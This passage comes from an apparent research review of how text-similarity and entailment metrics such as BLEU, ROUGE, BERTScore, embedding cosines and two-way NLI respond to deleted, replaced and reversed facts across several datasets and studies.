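BLEU averages 0.77 on replaced entities, well below BERTScore and the two embedding models. This may be because metrics do worse the more they depend on phrasing and word order. Among the ROUGE variants, ROUGE-1 averages 0.87, ROUGE-2 averages 0.82 and ROUGE-L averages 0.76.

This makes sense because GPT-4o wrote the two texts in a faithful pair separately. They contain the same names but may state the facts in a different order or combine them into different sentences. These choices strongly affect which runs of four words (4-grams) match, so scores vary among faithful pairs, and this variation can hide the effect of a changed name. In the example above, no candidate shares a 4-gram with the reference, so unsmoothed BLEU is 0 for all three. Longer texts usually share some 4-grams, but many of the matches still depend on phrasing.

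Embeddings and BERTScore don't depend on matching phrasing, so names account for more of the difference between a faithful and an altered pair. BERTScore did better here than its high scores for translations with a changed weekday or nationality might suggest. Those translations usually contained one such error, whereas an altered text in this study could have new names for up to 70% of its entities.

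BLEU does much better on deleted entities (0.90), probably because a large difference in length lowers its score whichever text is the reference.

### The size of the edits

The four types of edit also differ in size, which is another possible explanation for some of the results. On Codex, entity deletion cuts the average graph from 12.2 facts to 4.6, while relation deletion cuts it from 12.1 to 9.5. Replacement leaves the number of facts unchanged. The proportions are similar in the other datasets, where entity deletion removes 60–64% of the facts and relation deletion about 20–21%.

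The difference is partly due to the rule that a deletion must not leave an entity without links. Before editing, the average graph has exactly one fewer link than entities. If the graphs are connected, they must all be trees, with no loops. The program cannot delete a link to an entity that has no other link, and trees have many such links.

On Codex, entity deletions removed 7.2 of 13.2 entities on average, more than the five expected if the program chose each number from one to nine equally often. The check on the finished texts may explain the difference, because it passes small graphs more often, and deleting more entities leaves a smaller graph.

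A text with 4.6 facts is likely to be far shorter than one with 12.2, so a program that compared only word counts might detect most entity deletions. It would do worse on relation deletions, because losing a fifth of the facts may change the length no more than ordinary differences in style do. The 14 methods in the study do not include such a program, so it is unknown how close it would come to the 0.90 on deleted entities. Comparing the four datasets doesn't help either, because the share of deleted facts is almost the same in all of them.

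Length cannot explain the results for replacement. BERTScore still averages 0.90 on replaced entities and 0.68 on replaced relations, while text-embedding-3-large averages 0.92 and 0.75. These gaps are the study's best evidence that the type of edit matters.

But replacing an entity can also change more facts than replacing a relation, because it changes every fact that includes the entity. Suppose the program replaces one to eight items in a tree with 12 entities and 11 facts, with each number equally likely. Replacing entities would change about 59% of the facts on average, and replacing relations about 41%. The real figure for relations is probably lower, because the program can only replace a relation that has a listed substitute. Only four of FinDKG's 15 relations and four of Oregano's 18 have one.

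### SAGE's test of growing edits

In SAGE, Goel and colleagues test information sensitivity by comparing a document with edited versions of it. Some versions lose a continuous stretch of 15%, 50% or 90% of the document's tokens. Others gain Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text, equal to 15%, 50% or 100% of the document's length. Both kinds of edit occur at the beginning, middle and end of the document.

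The test covers 457,420 documents from six sources: biomedical papers, Paul Graham's essays, news articles, Amazon reviews, US bills and arguments. Amazon reviews make up 400,000 of them, but the paper also reports results for each source separately.

If p is the amount removed or inserted as a share of the original, the expected similarity is

expected similarity = 1 − p / (1 + p) = 1 / (1 + p)

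This is 0.87 for p = 0.15, 0.67 for p = 0.5 and 0.50 for p = 1. A metric's result is 1 minus its average distance from these values. The table gives averages over the six sources for six of the nine metrics, and then for two imaginary metrics that return the same number for every pair.

| Metric | Insertion | Removal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.905 |
| ROUGE | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.875 |
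| Levenshtein ratio (based on character edits) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.857 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.794 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| BM25 (a word-based search score) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.673 |
| *Always returns 1* | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.683 |
| *Always returns 0.667* | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.881 |

Jaccard similarity came first and BM25 last. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and text-embedding-3-small tied for best among the five embedding models. Goel and colleagues emphasise that the best traditional metric beat the best embedding by 14%.

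Comparison with hypothetical metrics shows that some of these scores mean little. A metric that always returned 1, whatever the edit, would score 0.683, slightly more than BM25. One that always returned 0.667 would score 0.881 and beat every real metric except Jaccard similarity, although the paper says that flat responses score poorly. On insertions, Gemini's model scored barely higher than the metric that always returns 1. If its cosine similarities never fell below the expected values, they averaged about 0.98, even though a third of the insertions doubled the document's length.

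Jaccard similarity's success on insertions also follows from its formula, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words that occur in either. If no word repeats and the inserted words are all new, the result is exactly 1 / (1 + p), where p is the ratio of inserted words to original words. A similar calculation predicts the ROUGE results. When the inserted words match nothing in the other text, the F1 of ROUGE-1 is 2 / (2 + p), which gives 0.880, close to the reported average of 0.883. For removals, the prediction is 0.869 and the reported average is 0.867.

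The expected values are harder to justify for removals. The formula gives an expected similarity of 0.53 for a document that has lost 90% of its text. Ordinary word overlap gives a much lower value, which a reader might well agree with.

The test therefore measures how well a score tracks the amount of changed text. It cannot show whether a metric detects that an important fact is missing, because deleting a warning and deleting an equally long greeting count the same. The results do confirm that word-counting metrics respond predictably to large changes in length, which is what they would need to detect deleted entities without comparing facts.

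### Tests with edits of equal size

Ma and colleagues asked people to introduce only one error into each news summary. Some errors changed a relation, such as "urged" becoming "discouraged", and others changed an entity. The researchers also recorded whether the wrong detail came from elsewhere in the article or from outside it. Each metric compared both summaries with the article and passed if it scored the original above the edited one.

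| Error | Pairs | BERTScore | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation, from the article | 116 | 81.0% | 51.7% | 39.7% |
| Relation, from outside | 76 | 88.2% | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Entity, from the article | 128 | 80.5% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| Entity, from outside | 115 | 88.7% | 86.1% | 87.0% |

BERTScore did about equally well on relation edits and entity edits. Each comparison has a 95% margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so a modest difference could still exist. ROUGE-2 and BLEU still did better on entity edits, by 14 to 25 points. Edit size may therefore explain more of the gap for BERTScore than for metrics that count n-grams.

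BLEU caught replacement names from outside the article much more often than names that already occurred in it (87.0% and 60.9%). The replacement names in the *Semantic-KG* texts were nearly always new, so they resemble the names BLEU caught more often. An error that reuses the article's words can even gain a match. For example, one person changed "St Louis was hit" to "St Louis pummeled", and "pummeled" appeared in the article.

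BERTScore's pass rate was lower, at 67.1%, when the edit replaced a time, duration or place with another from the article. Its AUC, which also compares summaries of different articles, was only 0.55 to 0.57 for all four kinds of error in the table.

These results make edit size a more plausible explanation but do not establish it, because the two studies also differ in other ways. Ma and colleagues compared summaries with much longer articles, whereas Wei and colleagues compared texts of similar length, except after deletions. Ma and colleagues also used only BERTScore's precision, computed with a model further trained on entailment.

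Qureshi and colleagues controlled size more strictly, since their synonym and random-word versions of each passage had the same number of tokens. With one word replaced and mean pooling, the synonym cosines would have to change by only about 0.00006 on average to match the set of random-word cosines. This suggests that the choice of word had very little influence once size was fixed, though the figure is hard to interpret because all the cosines may have been close together.

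Even when two edits are the same size, a metric can give a higher similarity score to the one that changes the meaning. In the insertion test by Keuren and colleagues, FastText, an older embedding model, gave negated sentences higher similarity to the originals than it gave sentences with an extra article.

### How to separate size from type

A better experiment would change the same number of facts with each type of edit. Li and colleagues make single changes to a sentence's meaning graph, such as removing one outer node, and the same approach would work for a graph of facts.

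In the earlier example, deleting protein P removes one fact and one name. Deleting the link between the two drugs also removes one fact but leaves all the names:

- Original: "drug A targets protein P and increases the effect of drug B, which treats disease D"
- Entity deletion: "drug A increases the effect of drug B, which treats disease D"
- Relation deletion: "drug A targets protein P. Drug B treats disease D."

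ROUGE-1 gives the entity deletion 0.86 and the relation deletion 0.77, the opposite of the pattern in the published results. The relation deletion scores lower because "increases the effect of" has more words than "targets protein P". One example proves little, but it shows why researchers need to control the number of words as well as the number of facts.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, describe two suitable controls for length. They re-examined a study of Reddit comments that had used the average cosine between comments to conclude that conservative users' comments became more alike after late 2022. They first cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. As the length rose from 10 to 150 words, the average cosine rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151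 with MPNet.

Their second control, a placebo, replaced each comment with a random comment of about the same length, taken from any group or month. This preserved only the pattern of lengths, yet it reproduced 81% of the difference between conservative and liberal users that the earlier study had attributed to content.

Liu and Shu found that length alone can change the cosine considerably, and that the effect depends on the model. They compared different comments with each other, so their figures do not show how far the cosine falls when a text loses half its facts.

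A faithful text of the same length as the altered one would serve as the placebo for edited texts. GPT-4o could write a full-length text from the original graph, then a second text that states all the same facts in fewer words. If a metric scored this shorter text as low as a text with deleted entities, the low score would be due to length. Large deletions would be difficult to match because 12 facts may not fit into the space of five. The experiment should therefore begin with one deleted fact and increase the number gradually, using the same graphs for every type of edit.

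Researchers should also report the F1 of a program that uses only the word counts of the two texts, with its threshold fitted in the usual way. If entity edits were still easier to catch than relation edits at every edit size, and the metrics clearly beat this program, the likely reason would be the names. If the gap closed as the edit sizes became equal, the published difference would mostly reflect how much text the edits had changed.

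## Why the same metric does well on one dataset and badly on another

Averaging a metric's scores over datasets hides large differences between datasets. Wei and colleagues built their texts from Codex (general knowledge), FinDKG (finance), Globi (interactions between species) and Oregano (drugs, genes and diseases). The table shows some of the widest spreads in detection F1. A detector that accepted every pair would score an F1 of about 0.667.

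| Metric and edit | Codex | FinDKG | Globi | Oregano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, deleted entities | 0.896 | 0.779 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
| text-embedding-3-large, replaced relations | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.655 |
| Sentence-T5-Base, replaced relations | 0.667 | 0.824 | 0.105 | 0.810 |
| Sentence-T5-Base, deleted relations | 0.800 | 0.571 | 0.095 | 0.626 |

The ranking of the metrics also changes between datasets. For edits that replaced a relation, Sentence-T5-Base ranked first of the eight similarity metrics on FinDKG and Oregano, but last on Codex and Globi. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large ranked first on Codex and Globi but only fourth on Oregano. A developer who chose a metric based on results in one subject could end up with the worst metric for another subject.

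### Replaced relations differ between datasets

The program that edited the graphs used a separate list of permitted replacements for each dataset, and the kinds of replacement differ between lists. The table gives examples, along with the F1 scores of text-embedding-3-large and DeBERTa-Large-MNLI, the study's entailment model.

| Dataset | Typical replacements | DeBERTa | text-embedding-3-large |
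|---|---|---|---|
| FinDKG | "raise" → "decrease"; "positive impact on" → "negative impact on" | 0.954 | 0.690 |
| Oregano | "increase effect" → "decrease effect" | 0.928 | 0.655 |
| Codex | "director" → "cast member"; "place of birth" → "place of death" | 0.700 | 0.884 |
| Globi | "parasite of" → "eats"; "preys on" → "lives near" | 0.692 | 0.753 |

In FinDKG and Oregano, the new statement is the opposite of the old one. In Codex and Globi, both statements can often be true. For example, a person can die in the city where they were born. Some replacements even follow from the original. The Globi list allows "pollinates" to become "visits", and an insect that pollinates a plant also visits it, so the edit makes the claim weaker but not false.

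An entailment model detects contradictions, so it should do better on opposites, and DeBERTa did. It averaged 0.94 on FinDKG and Oregano and 0.70 on Codex and Globi, a gap of more than four standard errors. It scored a perfect 1.000 on replaced entities in Codex, so those texts were not simply too hard for it. It scored only 0.744 on replaced entities in Globi, so something else about that dataset may also have lowered its score.

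Text-embedding-3-large shows the reverse pattern, averaging 0.67 on the opposites and 0.82 on the other two datasets. Opposites occur in similar contexts, which may give them similar embeddings. But about half of Codex's 69 relations and most of Globi's have a permitted replacement, compared with four relations each in FinDKG and Oregano. The program could probably change more facts in each Codex or Globi text, which would also make those edits easier to detect. The published scores are not enough to separate these two explanations. DeBERTa's result is more secure because it did better where the program had fewer relations to replace.

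Unlike the other similarity metrics, Sentence-T5-Base scored above 0.80 on both sets of opposites. A larger version of it ranked first of 29 on ChatGPT's paraphrases in the test by Li and colleagues, which used mainly contradictory sentences. This suggests that some embedding models do separate opposites well.

### The same rule can change more in one dataset than in another

Tests on logical formulas show how much the number of possible edits can matter to a metric's score. In *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) edited formulas from two datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, and compared each result with the original. After they swapped "and" with "or", the average BLEU was 0.88 on FOLIO and 0.79 on MALLS, so BLEU appears more sensitive on MALLS.

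However, the swap was possible in only 54% of the FOLIO formulas, compared with 92% in MALLS. The averages seem to include the unchanged formulas, because the paper explains some small drops by the small share of formulas affected. If the unchanged formulas score 1, the average drop for an edited formula is

FOLIO: (1 − 0.88) / 0.543 = 0.22

MALLS: (1 − 0.79) / 0.915 = 0.23

The difference between the datasets almost disappears. The same calculation for swapping "for all" with "there exists" gives drops of about 0.07 and 0.06.

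A metric can score differently on two datasets even when an edit applies to nearly every formula in both. When Thatikonda and colleagues replaced all names in the formulas with single letters, BLEU averaged 0.25 on FOLIO and 0.49 on MALLS. One possible reason is that FOLIO includes very simple formulas with no logical operators, which leave few symbols to match once the names are gone. BERTScore hardly differed (0.90 on FOLIO and 0.92 on MALLS), but its raw values cluster near the top of the scale anyway.

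The same edit can also do more damage in one language than in another, or to one system's output than to another's. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) edited machine translations from English into French, Spanish and German. In one test, a language model switched some past-tense verbs to another past tense, which should leave each sentence acceptable but make the document inconsistent. They measured how often a metric scored the original above the edited version. When the learned metric MetricX-24 scored translations by Aya 23, a weaker system, one sentence at a time, it scored the original higher for 86% of Spanish documents but only 52% of German ones.

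An annotator checked some of the French tense edits. Both versions were acceptable translations in 17 of 18 cases for Gemini-1.5 Pro, a stronger system, but in only 7 of 13 for Aya 23. The intended edit was the same for both systems, but it often introduced an error within the sentence in Aya 23's output and rarely did in Gemini's.

### Text length and the number of facts

Text length alone does not explain which datasets are hardest for the metrics. On deleted entities, all eight similarity metrics scored lower on FinDKG than on Codex or Oregano, with averages of 0.83 on FinDKG, 0.86 on Globi and 0.94 on both Codex and Oregano. A changed fact has less influence on the score of a longer text, so length would suggest that Globi, with about 13 facts and 200 words per text, is the hardest dataset and FinDKG, with five to seven facts and about 110 words, the easiest.

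One reason may be that the edits grow with the graph. Suppose a text has m facts, and the similarity score is the average of a separate score for each. If these vary independently between faithful texts with a standard deviation of σ, the average varies with a standard deviation of σ/√m. An edit that lowers the scores of k facts by d each lowers the average by kd/m. Relative to the ordinary variation, the drop is

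(kd/m) / (σ/√m) = kd / (σ√m)

If an edit always changes one fact, it becomes harder to detect as the number of facts in the text grows. If it changes a fixed share of the facts, it becomes easier to detect, because the drop in score stays the same while the ordinary variation in scores shrinks. Wei and colleagues allowed more edits in larger graphs, so their tests are closer to changing a fixed share. Going from 5.5 facts to 13 would then make the drop about 1.5 times as large relative to the variation. This estimate assumes that facts vary independently, which real facts do not, so it shows only the direction of the effect.

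Text length could explain FinDKG's low scores on deleted entities but not Globi's, where BERTScore and BLEU scored above 0.91 and the three embedding models only 0.79 to 0.84. Length also doesn't explain why text-embedding-3-large did so much worse on replaced relations in Oregano than in Codex, since the Oregano texts for that edit were shorter, at 87 words compared with 155.

The translation tests isolate the effect of length better because they change the amount of text scored at once while keeping the documents and edits the same. Dahan and colleagues scored overlapping windows of one, three, six or nine sentences and averaged the results for each document. When they removed, repeated or shuffled about a fifth of the sentences, nearly all the metrics rated the original better in 90–100% of cases with one-sentence windows. Accuracy generally fell with longer windows. For a metric that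 prompts GPT-4o-mini to find translation errors, accuracy on removed sentences was about 90% with one sentence, 93% with three and 75% with nine.

They attribute the fall mainly to dilution by the surrounding text. Alignment probably contributes too, because a one-sentence window compares a missing or misplaced sentence directly with the reference sentence it should match.

When an edit changed individual words, lengthening the window from one sentence to nine made almost no difference to how often BERTScore ranked the original above the edited version. The rate stayed at 79% when the edit replaced a repeated term with a synonym, and went from 66% to 68% when the edit changed the tense. Dilution may still shrink the gap between the two scores, because a ranking test ignores the size of that gap. A smaller gap would affect results more if the test used a fixed threshold.

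### Specialist names

Globi's texts are full of Latin species names, and Oregano's contain names of genes and chemical compounds. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually keep common words whole but split rare ones into pieces. BERTScore averages over tokens, so without extra weighting a name split into six pieces has six times the influence of a name that stays whole. If replacing a name in a 200-token text lowers the best-match similarity of each of the name's tokens by 0.15, the score falls by 0.0045 for the six-piece name and by 0.00075 for the whole one.

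ROUGE scores can also depend on how a program splits text into words. The Oregano prompts include the compound "2-(6-methylpyridin-2-yl)-n-pyridin-4-ylquinazolin-4-amine", which counts as eleven words if the program splits at punctuation but one if it splits only at spaces. In a text of 120 words, replacing the compound could lower ROUGE-1 by about 0.09 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

Entity edits should therefore be easier for BERTScore to detect in Globi and Oregano. Its average on deleted entities was 0.96 there, compared with 0.84 on Codex and FinDKG, but FinDKG's small graphs could explain much of that gap. On replaced entities the averages were 0.93 and 0.88, a difference well within the margin of error. Splitting names into tokens can also make a replacement harder to detect, since two drugs of the same class often have names with the same ending and could share some tokens.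 Wei and colleagues did not count the tokens in each name, so their results do not test this explanation directly.

Unfamiliar names could also hurt sentence embeddings if a model has seen too few texts about a species to represent it well. The three embedding models averaged 0.76 on replaced entities in Globi, compared with 0.96 across the other three datasets. Metrics that compare tokens or words did much better on the same Globi pairs, with 0.93 for BERTScore and 0.90 for ROUGE-1.

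But the embedding models did very well on Oregano (0.97 to 0.99), so specialist vocabulary alone cannot be the reason. The rule that a replacement must have the same type as the original may explain it better. Oregano has 11 broad types, so one "compound" can replace any other, however different its use. Globi's types appear to be biological families, such as Euphausiidae, the main family of krill. The program would then replace one krill species with another, and the two might even share the first half of their Latin name. A sentence embedding could place two such texts close together, whereas a word-based metric would still count the changed word as a difference. In that case, replacing an entity is a subtler edit in Globi than in the other datasets, just as replacing a relation is.

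### How much faithful texts differ in wording

In a dataset where faithful texts can differ a lot in wording, the scores of faithful pairs vary more, so a drop of the same size is harder to recognise. Suppose an edit lowers the average score by 0.05, and the scores of faithful and altered pairs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.02, a random faithful pair scores higher than a random altered pair 96% of the time. If it is 0.08, this falls to 67%.

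FinDKG probably allows more variation in wording than the other datasets because many of its relations are vague. Wei and colleagues had to give GPT-4o a definition of each one. In the sample texts, "Relate_To" becomes "is related to policies of" in one place and "has a relationship with" in another. This could explain why the ROUGE metrics had very low F1 scores on FinDKG's replaced relations. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L both scored 0.216, which is consistent with accepting only four of 32 faithful pairs, and ROUGE-1 scored even lower. However, the study does not include the similarity scores of the faithful pairs, which would show whether their wording varied more.

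Translation provides clearer evidence. In tests by Dahan and colleagues, the original word or phrase also occurred in the reference for 56% of synonym edits, 53% of conjunction edits and 25% of tense edits. BERTScore, with one-sentence windows, scored the original higher than the edited version for 79%, 77% and 66% of these edits, respectively. Both sets of figures rank the three kinds of edit in the same order, but three kinds are too few to establish a trend. Most of the edited sentences were still acceptable translations, so the higher BERTScore figures mainly reflect how often the original wording matched the reference. Even when an edit only split a long sentence in two, which should be harmless, BLEU and BERTScore scored the original higher at least 95% of the time.

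Metrics can also miss shared content when people write in different languages. Makaiová and colleagues asked two people to list the factual claims in each of 120 Czech and Slovak news comments. They then measured edit similarity, which is based on how many changes would turn one text into the other. The two people's lists scored 28.3 out of 100 against each other, while language models' lists scored 30.7 to 34.9 against a person's list. The people's score was lower partly because they sometimes wrote equivalent claims in different languages, one in Czech and the other in Slovak. A language-model judge ranked the agreement between people second of the five comparisons. The comparison slightly favours the models, because each model's score came from whichever person's list it matched better.

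The number of claims mattered even more in this study because any unmatched claim scored zero. On a separate set of 60 Czech comments, the researchers told the models how many claims to extract. This raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's average BERTScore from 52.8 to 83.4 and its edit similarity from 35.6 to 55.8. GPT-4o mini went from the best of the four model set-ups to the worst on every metric. Some of the apparent difference in similarity between datasets may therefore come from how much each text includes.

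### Thresholds that do not transfer

Sentence-T5-Base has the lowest scores in the opening table on Globi. Those scores are consistent with the metric accepting two of 40 faithful pairs in the deleted-relation test, two of 36 in the replaced-relation test, and no altered pairs in either. The threshold was far too high for Globi's texts, possibly because it was set using validation pairs on other subjects.

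The low scores of the faithful pairs are harder to explain. Some embedding models cut off text after a fixed number of tokens. Globi has the longest texts, and its Latin names probably split into many tokens. If that happened here, two faithful texts that presented the same facts in a different order would lose different facts, and their similarity would fall.

Text length alone can make a score threshold unsuitable. Dahan and colleagues scored the same unedited translations using different window sizes. The average MetricX-24 score, where higher means more errors, was 1.86 for single sentences and 4.85 for nine-sentence windows. A limit of 3 would accept the average single sentence but reject the average nine-sentence window. BERTScore barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82.

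### Small samples and overlapping causes

Some of the spread is probably chance. A chi-square test checks whether four scores differ by more than their standard errors would predict. The p-value is about 0.06 for BERTScore on deleted entities and about 0.05 for text-embedding-3-large on replaced relations. Both are weak evidence of real differences, especially since these examples stand out for their wide spread. The differences for Sentence-T5-Base on relation edits are far too large to be chance, but they mostly reflect the failed thresholds.

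The study's mixed-effects model gave a similar result. It estimated how much each of the 14 methods gained or lost on each dataset compared with Codex. Of these 42 effects, only that of Sentence-T5-Base on Globi was significant, at −0.413 (p = 0.002). If Sentence-T5-Base had accepted every Globi pair with a relation edit, the effect would have been about −0.13.

The subject may still matter for the other 41 results, because the model probably overstated their standard errors. If the standard errors were based only on the residual variance, six effects would be significant. Four involve the failed thresholds of Sentence-T5-Base and the three ROUGE metrics. The other two are the lower scores of OpenAI's two embedding models on Globi, which are consistent with Globi's replacements being subtler.

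The type of relation replaced is the best-supported of these causes, because DeBERTa's scores can be compared across different edits within the same dataset. The other causes overlap too much to separate. Globi has the longest texts, the most Latin names and apparently the closest replacements, while FinDKG has the fewest facts and the vaguest relations. Four datasets are too few for a regression on the published F1 scores to estimate how much each of these causes contributes.

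The text pairs are public, however, so researchers could test several of the causes. Plotting the scores of the faithful pairs for each dataset would show whether their wording varies more in FinDKG and whether one threshold could suit all four datasets. Giving each species a short, common name and using it in both texts of a pair would show how much the Latin names matter. If the embedding models still did badly on Globi's replaced entities, neither unfamiliar names nor the way tokenisers split them could be the main reason.

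## Entailment models and language-model judges on the same edits

BLEU, BERTScore and cosine similarity all measure how alike two texts are. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, a task called natural language inference (NLI). It returns the probabilities that the second text follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral), and these add up to 1.

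### Entailment in two directions

Two texts mean the same thing only if each follows from the other, so two-way NLI runs the model twice, swapping the texts for the second run. The table shows a perfect model's results for the reference "drug A increases the effect of drug B and slows its breakdown".

| Candidate | Candidate follows from reference? | Reference follows from candidate? | ROUGE-1 F1 |
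|---|---|---|---|
| drug A boosts drug B and makes it break down more slowly | yes | yes | 0.42 |
| drug A increases the effect of drug B | yes | no | 0.80 |
| drug A increases the effect of drug B, slows its breakdown and causes nausea | no | yes | 0.92 |
| drug A decreases the effect of drug B and slows its breakdown | no | no | 0.92 |

An omission fails only the second check, and an addition fails only the first. ROUGE's precision and recall also distinguish omissions from additions, but they count matching words, so the candidate with the reversed claim scores higher than both the omission and the faithful rewording.

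Baral uses the lower of the two entailment probabilities as the score, while Chen and Eger average them when scoring translations. A pure omission with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.04 would score 0.04 by the first method and 0.51 by the second. The choice therefore matters most to users who disagree about whether an omission changes the meaning.

### Statutes with reversed legal force

Baral's *LexFlip* compares two-way NLI and an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to rate a pair of texts) with seven BERTScore and embedding metrics on edited Quebec statutes. Baral filtered out edits that broke French grammar, so a metric could not succeed just by detecting grammatical errors.

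Each method scores a sentence s against itself, against its edited version s′, and against an unrelated sentence u from the same statutes. With m as the score,

margin fraction = [m(s, s) − m(s, s′)] / [m(s, s) − m(s, u)]

A margin fraction of 0 means the edited sentence scores as high as an exact copy, and 1 means it scores as low as an unrelated sentence. BERTScore with the French model CamemBERTv2 averages 1.000 for exact copies, 0.982 for edited sentences and 0.193 for unrelated sentences, so its margin fraction is 0.018 / 0.807, or 0.022.

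| Method | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin fraction | Identical pair ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way NLI | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 93.3% |
| NLI, original to edited only | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 | 77.7% |
| NLI, edited to original only | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 | 77.2% |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 86.3% |
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 99.2% |
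| LaBSE embeddings | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 | 100% |
| BERTScore, CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 100% |

The edits barely changed the scores of the seven similarity metrics and changed two-way NLI scores far more, although two-way NLI made some ranking mistakes and the similarity metrics made none. Two-way NLI did better than either direction alone, probably because many of the edits swap "must" and "may". A duty to do something usually implies permission to do it, so entailment may fail in only one direction for each of these edits.

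The entailment model gave a sentence paired with itself an average probability of 0.78, and only 1.3% of sentences reached 0.99. Some researchers require a metric to give identical texts the top score, but Baral points out that this rule would exclude the method that responded most to the edits. The low scores are still a practical problem, since a threshold of 0.8 could reject an exact copy.

Some edits were hard for nearly every method. Averaged over 13 scoring methods, the margin fraction was 0.333 for removing a negation and 0.256 for multiplying an amount by ten, but only 0.069 for swapping "and" and "or". It was lowest, at 0.035, for swapping "insurer" and "insured", although only 14 sentences had this edit.

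The LLM judge was a DeepSeek model told to score sentences on a ten-point scale and deduct one point for each legal error. It gave edited sentences an average of 6.69, perhaps because it counted a reversed clause as a single error. When Baral compared prompts, the margin fraction rose from 0.421 with the full instructions to 0.687 with a bare request, whereas repeating a prompt changed it by only 0.002. Baral does not explain why 0.421 differs from the 0.370 in the main results. With the right prompt, the judge can match two-way NLI. It gave 4.72 to sentences in which a duty had become a permission but 8.02 to those in which a permission had become a duty, so it seems to have rated how serious a change was as well as whether there was one.

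### Length and human ratings

Baral also tested the methods on insurance clauses that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified. Five law students had rated each version from 1 to 10 on how well it kept the legal meaning.

| Method | Correlation with ratings | Margin fraction in *LexFlip* |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| BERTScore, FlauBERT (best similarity metric) | 0.482 | 0.035 |
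| Two-way NLI | 0.395 | 0.670 |

Difference in length agreed with the ratings better than any BERTScore, embedding or NLI metric did. It also did better than the typical student, whose ratings correlated at 0.597 with the average of the other four. The raters deducted points for each error, and the most common error was omission, which usually shortens a text. A developer who chose a metric by its correlation with these ratings could end up with one whose score hardly changes when "must" becomes "may".

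The students also disagreed a great deal, with three giving average ratings of 7.61 and the other two 4.34, so their ratings are a noisy standard. Across the 13 methods, the rank correlation between the two columns was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.75. This interval is too wide to show whether methods that agree with people tend to detect reversed clauses.

### Adding faithful rewordings

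Because *LexFlip* contains no faithful rewordings, a method that gave a low score to any change in wording would also have a high margin fraction. Two-way NLI's margin fraction of 0.670 therefore does not prove that it responds to meaning. Baral also cautions that many of the edits involve negations, quantifiers or opposites, which are common in the data used to train entailment models, so the model may respond to the form of the edit and not to its legal effect. Baral assigned the labels without asking lawyers to check them.

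Chen and Eger's *MENLI* tests provide the missing comparison for English because they require a metric to score a faithful paraphrase above a near copy whose meaning has been changed. The table gives average accuracy over their translation datasets, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Metric | Correct, changes in content | Correct, including errors of fluency | Correlation with human ratings of translations |
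|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 27.2% | 32.9% | 0.380 |
| BERTScore | 60.9% | 65.3% | 0.620 |
| BLEURT | 79.8% | 74.8% | 0.708 |
| Two-way NLI (DeBERTa) | 92.3% | 86.6% | 0.439 |

Two-way NLI did far better than BERTScore, although BERTScore's averages are somewhat better than Chen and Eger suggest when they describe it as at or below chance. Two-way NLI was also the least affected by wording. Its accuracy differed by only two percentage points between paraphrases close to the original and paraphrases further from it, compared with up to 15 points for other metrics. This is good evidence that the NLI model was not simply penalising every change.

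It only partly answers Baral's second concern, because these edits also include negations and wrong numbers. Another entailment model, with extra training on difficult examples of this kind, scored 92.1%, so the result does not depend on that extra training. Chen and Eger used the same datasets to pick the best of 15 ways to combine the probabilities, but when they picked the formula using other data, accuracy on altered translations changed by less than one point.

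In ordinary translation scoring, two-way NLI agreed with human ratings much less than BERTScore did, and it was mostly at chance on errors such as typing mistakes and scrambled words. Human raters care about fluency as well as content. Chen and Eger also suspect that the NLI training data is too unlike real translations, because it contains many artificial sentences about people doing everyday things.

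Their solution is to rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average:

combined score = w × NLI score + (1 − w) × other metric

One example shows why a small weight on the NLI score is enough. In the reference, President George W. Bush "says he believes in markets", and the altered version changes "he" to "she". BERTScore gives the faithful rewording 0.980 and the altered version 0.982, while their NLI scores are 0.951 and 0.000. Without the rescaling, giving the NLI score a weight of 0.2 produces combined scores of 0.974 and 0.786. Across the translation tests, this weight raised BERTScore's accuracy on altered pairs by about a quarter and its correlation with human ratings by about 4%.

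### Retraining metrics on negations

A developer can also train an existing metric further. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* does this with 68,780 sentence pairs. Half are negated or otherwise contradictory, labelled 0, and half are paraphrases generated by a language model, labelled 1. The researchers mixed in human ratings of translations so that the metric would still detect other errors. They trained a small version of BLEURT to create NegBLEURT, and an MPNet sentence-embedding model to create NegMPNet.

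The table shows each metric's sensitivity to errors in the *DEMETR* translations. Higher values mean that the error lowers the score more.

| Error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Replaced name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Removed name | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changed gender | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
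| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

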